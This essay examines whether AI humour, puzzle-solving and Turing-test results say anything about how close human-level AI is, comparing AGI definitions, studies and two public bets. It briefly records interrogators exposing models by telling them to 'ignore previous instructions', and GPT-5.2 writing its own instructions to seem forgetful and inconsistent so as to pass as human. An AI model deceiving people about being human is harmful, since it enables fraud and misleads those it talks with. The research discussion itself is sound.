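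This is some evidence that pattern finding can be engineered separately from general intelligence, but the comparison is uneven. The general models saw only three examples of each puzzle and had to find the rule on the spot, whereas VARC had to train on each puzzle before attempting it. Learning a rule from 24 examples and many rounds of training is also closer to sorting photographs into known classes than to solving a Bongard problem.

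*Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for visual puzzles. Its model, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 73.8%, compared with 40.3% for GPT-5.2 and 88.4% for people. The model's training included predicting what the picture in the correct answer would look like. But other small models scored 62% to 69% after ordinary fine-tuning, so most of its advantage over GPT-5.2 probably came from practice on similar questions. Like HumorGen, the small model that wrote jokes, the puzzle model started from a network with broad general training.

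Astra's success provides little evidence about whether engineers can build pattern recognition separately from general intelligence, because Astra, unlike Deep Blue, is a general model. It writes software, does mathematics and plays unfamiliar games, and it may use the same general ability for all three.

ARC Prize designed its tests to measure the gap between AI and human-level intelligence, and Astra has almost closed that gap on the latest one. Yet ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the third version that a near-perfect score would not be proof of human-level AI, so this does not seem to be the habit Kurzweil complained about, in which people think less of a goal once a machine has reached it.

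If ARC Prize is right, then either machines can find abstract patterns before they have general intelligence, or the games test only part of that ability. A scientist also looks for rules in a few observations, but has to decide which observations matter and may never learn whether the rule was correct. Giving Astra newly drawn Bongard problems would be a modest first step towards deciding between the two possibilities, since it would show whether Astra's skill carries over to pictures where it has to come up with the relevant feature itself.

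When both abilities are measured against ordinary adults, machines learned to write short jokes before they learned to solve simple puzzles about shapes. GPT-3.5 could write short jokes that raters preferred to most ordinary adults' attempts. At about that time, Mitchell (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4, a more capable model, was far behind people on ConceptARC, a set of such puzzles. No model matched ordinary people on them until o3 in 2025, and o3 did so only when the grids were in digits.

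## What these abilities say about claims of near-term human-level AI

Machines learned to write passable jokes before they could solve simple puzzles about shapes, which is a problem for anyone who uses humour to judge how close human-level AI is. Some people argue that machines aren't funny, so human-level AI must be far off. Others argue that it has arrived because machines now pass as human in conversation. Still others dismiss both facts and look at whether machines can do paid work or AI research. All of them rely on some definition of human-level AI, and these definitions differ a lot in how much humour and emotion they include.

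### What the definitions include

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition without being able to write a sitcom, because professional comedy is a tiny part of the economy. Meeting it without understanding feelings would be harder, since teachers, managers and salespeople all need to do that. But the definition requires only "most" work, so a system could perhaps meet it through accounting, programming and similar jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a cruder standard that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also generate billions.

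In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. Krakauer explains that they distinguish depth (how well a system does particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The levels are based on percentiles of performance. A machine with no sense of humour might therefore reach a high level, depending on which tasks an evaluator chooses to measure breadth.

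Hendrycks and colleagues leave humour out of their ten domains but include emotional understanding in three places. Working out what someone feels comes under common sense (2 points out of 100), attributing beliefs to other people has its own 2 points, and recognising facial expressions is part of visual perception (4 points). A machine that couldn't understand emotions at all would therefore lose at most 8 points. It would fall short of the 100 that counts as AGI, but someone who looked only at the total might hardly notice. When they scored GPT-5 in 2025, it got 57 overall, with full marks for attributing beliefs and zero for storing long-term memories, so by this definition memory was a much bigger obstacle than emotion.

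The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, uses the most demanding definition of the four. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which on its face includes comedy writers and therapists. A system that surpassed nearly all scientists, lawyers and programmers but wrote only average sitcoms would not qualify.

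### Whether weak jokes mean that it is far off

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical forecast, predicts that AI at the end of 2027 "still can't tell novel funny jokes" and that people will broadly acknowledge a plateau in language models. Inferring from bad jokes that human-level AI is distant requires assuming that human-level AI includes being funny and that machines will improve at humour slowly.

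Kurzweil accepted the first premise and rejected the second. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he kept to his date of 2029 for human-level AI and recalled a conference of several hundred AI experts at Stanford in 2000. By his account, about 80% of them agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take a hundred years.

The second premise is the weaker one, because predicting when models will catch up requires knowing how fast their scores are improving, as well as how low they are today. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 90% in about 14 months, so a forecaster who in mid-2025 took models' failure at abstract puzzles as a sign of slow progress would have been badly wrong. Joke writing might be different, but nobody seems to have repeated the same blind comparison between models and professional comedians over several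 years, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Even if humour is the last ability machines master, a machine's bad jokes would show only that it hasn't reached human level. The remaining gap could take six months or thirty years to close. Bad jokes are good evidence that human-level AI isn't here yet only if the definition requires good ones. They are clearly evidence on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but irrelevant on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

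### Whether passing as human means that it has arrived

The opposite argument usually relies on the Turing test. Jones and Bergen ran a version of it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; first results released in 2025). Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Across 1,023 games of up to five minutes, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time.

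GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Its rate of passing as human fell to 36% when it had only some background about the game and instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. GPT-4o reached 21% with similarly minimal instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, reached 23%.

ELIZA's result is a serious problem for reading the test as a measure of general intelligence. Interrogators took ELIZA and GPT-4o for people about equally often, although only GPT-4o could write programs and explain cartoons. Some chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure humanlikeness instead of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would.

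Interrogators still asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. Kapor had expected questions about bodies and feelings to expose a machine, yet questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

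Kapor may have been right about experiences that people write about less often. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier Turing test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Turing's five-minute figure was part of a prediction, not a criterion for thinking, though it is often treated as his standard. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it comes from his separate prediction that, around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without its persona, because interrogators were right about it only 64% of the time.

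### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a much harder test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Each side has one member on a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee appoints three judges and three people, called foils, who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, 24 hours in total. The candidates may invent their life stories, and the judges mustn't know the foils.

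The judges then say whether each candidate is human or a machine, and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake.

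A computer that the judges can't tell apart from the humans could easily fail the test. Suppose each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer then convinces at least two judges 84% of the time, but it meets both this condition and the ranking condition only 9/16 of the time, or 56%. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. Over three trials, its chance is 18% (0.5625³) if it must pass all of them and 92% if it must pass only one. The committee would have to settle this before the first interview, or either side could dispute the result.

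| | Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two | 30 to 100 minutes per game, about five questions |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and online workers | Volunteers from a university database |
| Human rivals | Three | One per game | One per game |
| Models | None yet | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and others | GPT-5.2 |
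| To pass | Convince two judges and equal or outrank two people | Judges no better than chance | Judges no different from chance |

The time limit is the largest difference between the bet and the published tests. A typical conversation in the five-minute games had only eight messages, and a person can keep up an adopted persona for that long. Evidently a model can too. Over two hours, a judge can return to an early anecdote, ask for a joke about it, and check whether the candidate's opinions are still consistent.

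Jones and Bergen addressed part of this worry with a 15-minute version, in which interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of 150 games. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran even longer games, in which 36 judges questioned GPT-5.2 and a person in Finnish. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, with three undecided. The researchers had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from written Finnish.

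That difference misled the judges. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only two. The model also wrote its own instructions to be forgetful, a little inconsistent and sometimes lightly humorous. So a newer model could work out for itself much of how to seem human, which Bergen had doubted the models he tested could do.

However, thirty-six games are too few to show that nobody could tell the difference. The study counted a pass when the judges' score was not significantly different from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length wouldn't give the model away. Each game had only about five questions, so the longer sessions probably gave the judges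 less extra evidence than the added time would suggest.

As of early October 2026, no computer seems to have won the bet for Kurzweil, or even to have taken the test under the bet's rules. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in October 2025 gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Kurzweil expected many dubious claims of success before a real one. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was.

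Even if Kurzweil won his bet, that wouldn't show that machines match people at everything. That conclusion would follow only if humour and conversation were the last abilities machines acquired, or depended on all the others. The models of 2025 are a counterexample for short conversations, because GPT-4.5 passed as human in five-minute chats in the same year that o3 solved 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Two hours with sceptical judges would draw on far more knowledge, so a win would be better evidence, but it still wouldn't show whether the machine could run a laboratory for a year.

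### Whether only work and research matter

Someone who cares about the economy may reasonably ignore all this. A company that replaces its accountants with software doesn't need the software to master humour. On this view, the important question is when machines will be able to do most paid work, or do AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that by its own measurements it already has an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

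The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is only a rough way to combine a panel's answers. In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

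Part of the gap between the dates of 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions of human-level AI. Suppose machines overtake the best professionals in another 5% of occupations every year from the start of 2028. They would pass half of all occupations in 2038 and the last in 2048. Two forecasters who agreed on this pace would still give dates ten years apart if one required machines to win in most occupations and the other in every occupation. The date for every occupation depends on the hardest one, which might be comedy writing, psychotherapy or something nobody has thought to test.

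Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that can do all of AI research without people "Recursive AI", and list it separately from AGI because it could arrive earlier or later. Such a system wouldn't obviously need a sense of humour. If it came first, it might soon produce AI that has one, so AI's inability to write good jokes in 2028 would be very weak evidence about what it could do in 2030.

Jokes may not improve as quickly, because research on humour depends on finding out whether people laugh. A program can check a proof or run code thousands of times an hour, but the automated judges of jokes built so far give higher scores for qualities that people don't value, such as length. An automated researcher would have to build a better judge or wait for human audiences. Research on comforting people would also be slow, because the results that matter may take months to appear. These abilities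 could therefore lag behind even if research in mathematics and programming sped up enormously.

The claim that humour and emotion don't matter also fails when judged by practical effects. Jones and Bergen point out that a model that passes as a person could be used for fraud or misinformation, and passing for five minutes may be all that a fraudster needs. A model can do such harm long before it reaches human level on any of the definitions. Emotional skill also affects which jobs machines can take over, since a person choosing between a human tutor and an automated one will care whether the tutor notices when they are confused. The claim does hold in a narrower form, because machines could transform the economy or AI research while still writing poor comedy. Poor comedy is therefore no reason to dismiss forecasts that they will.

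### A bet on knowing when to laugh

On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a public bet between Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet lists ten tasks involving humour, work and research. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

The first task is to watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without giving away spoilers or making anything up, and answer questions about the characters' motives. Others are to understand new novels in the same way, master almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write legal briefs that cite only real cases, and write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require work good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, a screenwriting Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

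Marcus (2022) proposed a film task in a $100,000 bet he drafted for Elon Musk, but that version asked only for an account of elements such as the characters and their conflicts. A later version also required knowing when to laugh. This requires judgement more than amusement, because a machine could pass by predicting when other people will laugh. It might also pass by noticing when the actors pause, so a fair version would need some jokes that nobody on screen reacts to.

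Brundage needs machines to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so he could win the bet even if they fail the film task, but he would lose if they fail all three prize-level tasks. The bet therefore depends more on whether machines can produce at least one kind of exceptional work than on whether they understand humour. Both men still agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, and their rules don't allow a separate system for each task.

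Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those stakes he would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, though both men have promised to give their money to charity whatever happens. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance, but that forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games suggest that the video game task may be within reach, although most commercial games are longer and messier. The bet has more than a year to run, and its judges don't appear to have ruled on any task.

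### What a convincing test would need

Neither bet would show whether a machine is as funny as a professional or as helpful as a good therapist. A convincing test of humour would start with new material, such as jokes that comedians and the machine both write about the same week's events, so that neither could rely on old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch systems that have trained on the answers. Fresh topics serve the same purpose and avoid rephrasing jokes, which often ruins them.

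The audience shouldn't know who wrote each joke. One performer should deliver them all, because if the comedians performed their own jokes and a synthetic voice read the machine's, the test would mostly measure delivery. The performer shouldn't know who wrote each joke either, or might unconsciously put more effort into some than others. To compare the machine with professionals, the organisers should also give both the same number of drafts and try-outs.

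Three judges are far too few for this. If a large audience is asked to choose between pairs of jokes, the margin of error on the machine's share of the votes is about

1.96 × 0.5 / √*n*

for *n* independent choices, so it takes roughly 400 choices to get within five percentage points. In practice it would take more, because 400 people who hear the same two jokes reveal a lot about those jokes and very little about their writers. The test needs many topics, several comedians and more than one kind of audience.

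For the film task, organisers could record when preview audiences laugh, then ask the machine to mark the funny moments without hearing the laughter. They should compare its accuracy with that of people watching alone for the first time, who won't match the audience perfectly either. This would give Marcus and Brundage's judges a numerical measure of "knowing when to laugh".

Tests of conversation need more demanding judges. Jones and Bergen suggest sessions of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Practice could matter most, since the Finnish judges kept trusting colloquial language because nobody told them how often it misled them. A few games with feedback might have stopped them. If trained judges still did no better than chance over several hours, that would be much stronger evidence than any result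 so far.

Emotional support needs the longest test. Researchers could compare people's wellbeing over several months after they agreed in advance to write regularly to either a professional or a machine, without knowing which, while a clinician watched for danger. Keeping them unaware would be hard, because a machine that replies at any hour and remembers everything is easy to recognise. It would have to reply at human speed and only during office hours. Researchers could include a second group who knew which they were writing to, to measure how much not knowing affected the results.

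Finally, the same system would have to take all of these tests, along with others in subjects such as science and planning. A machine built only to write jokes could beat every comedian it was tested against, but that would be better evidence that humour can be mastered without human-level general intelligence than that human-level AI had arrived.
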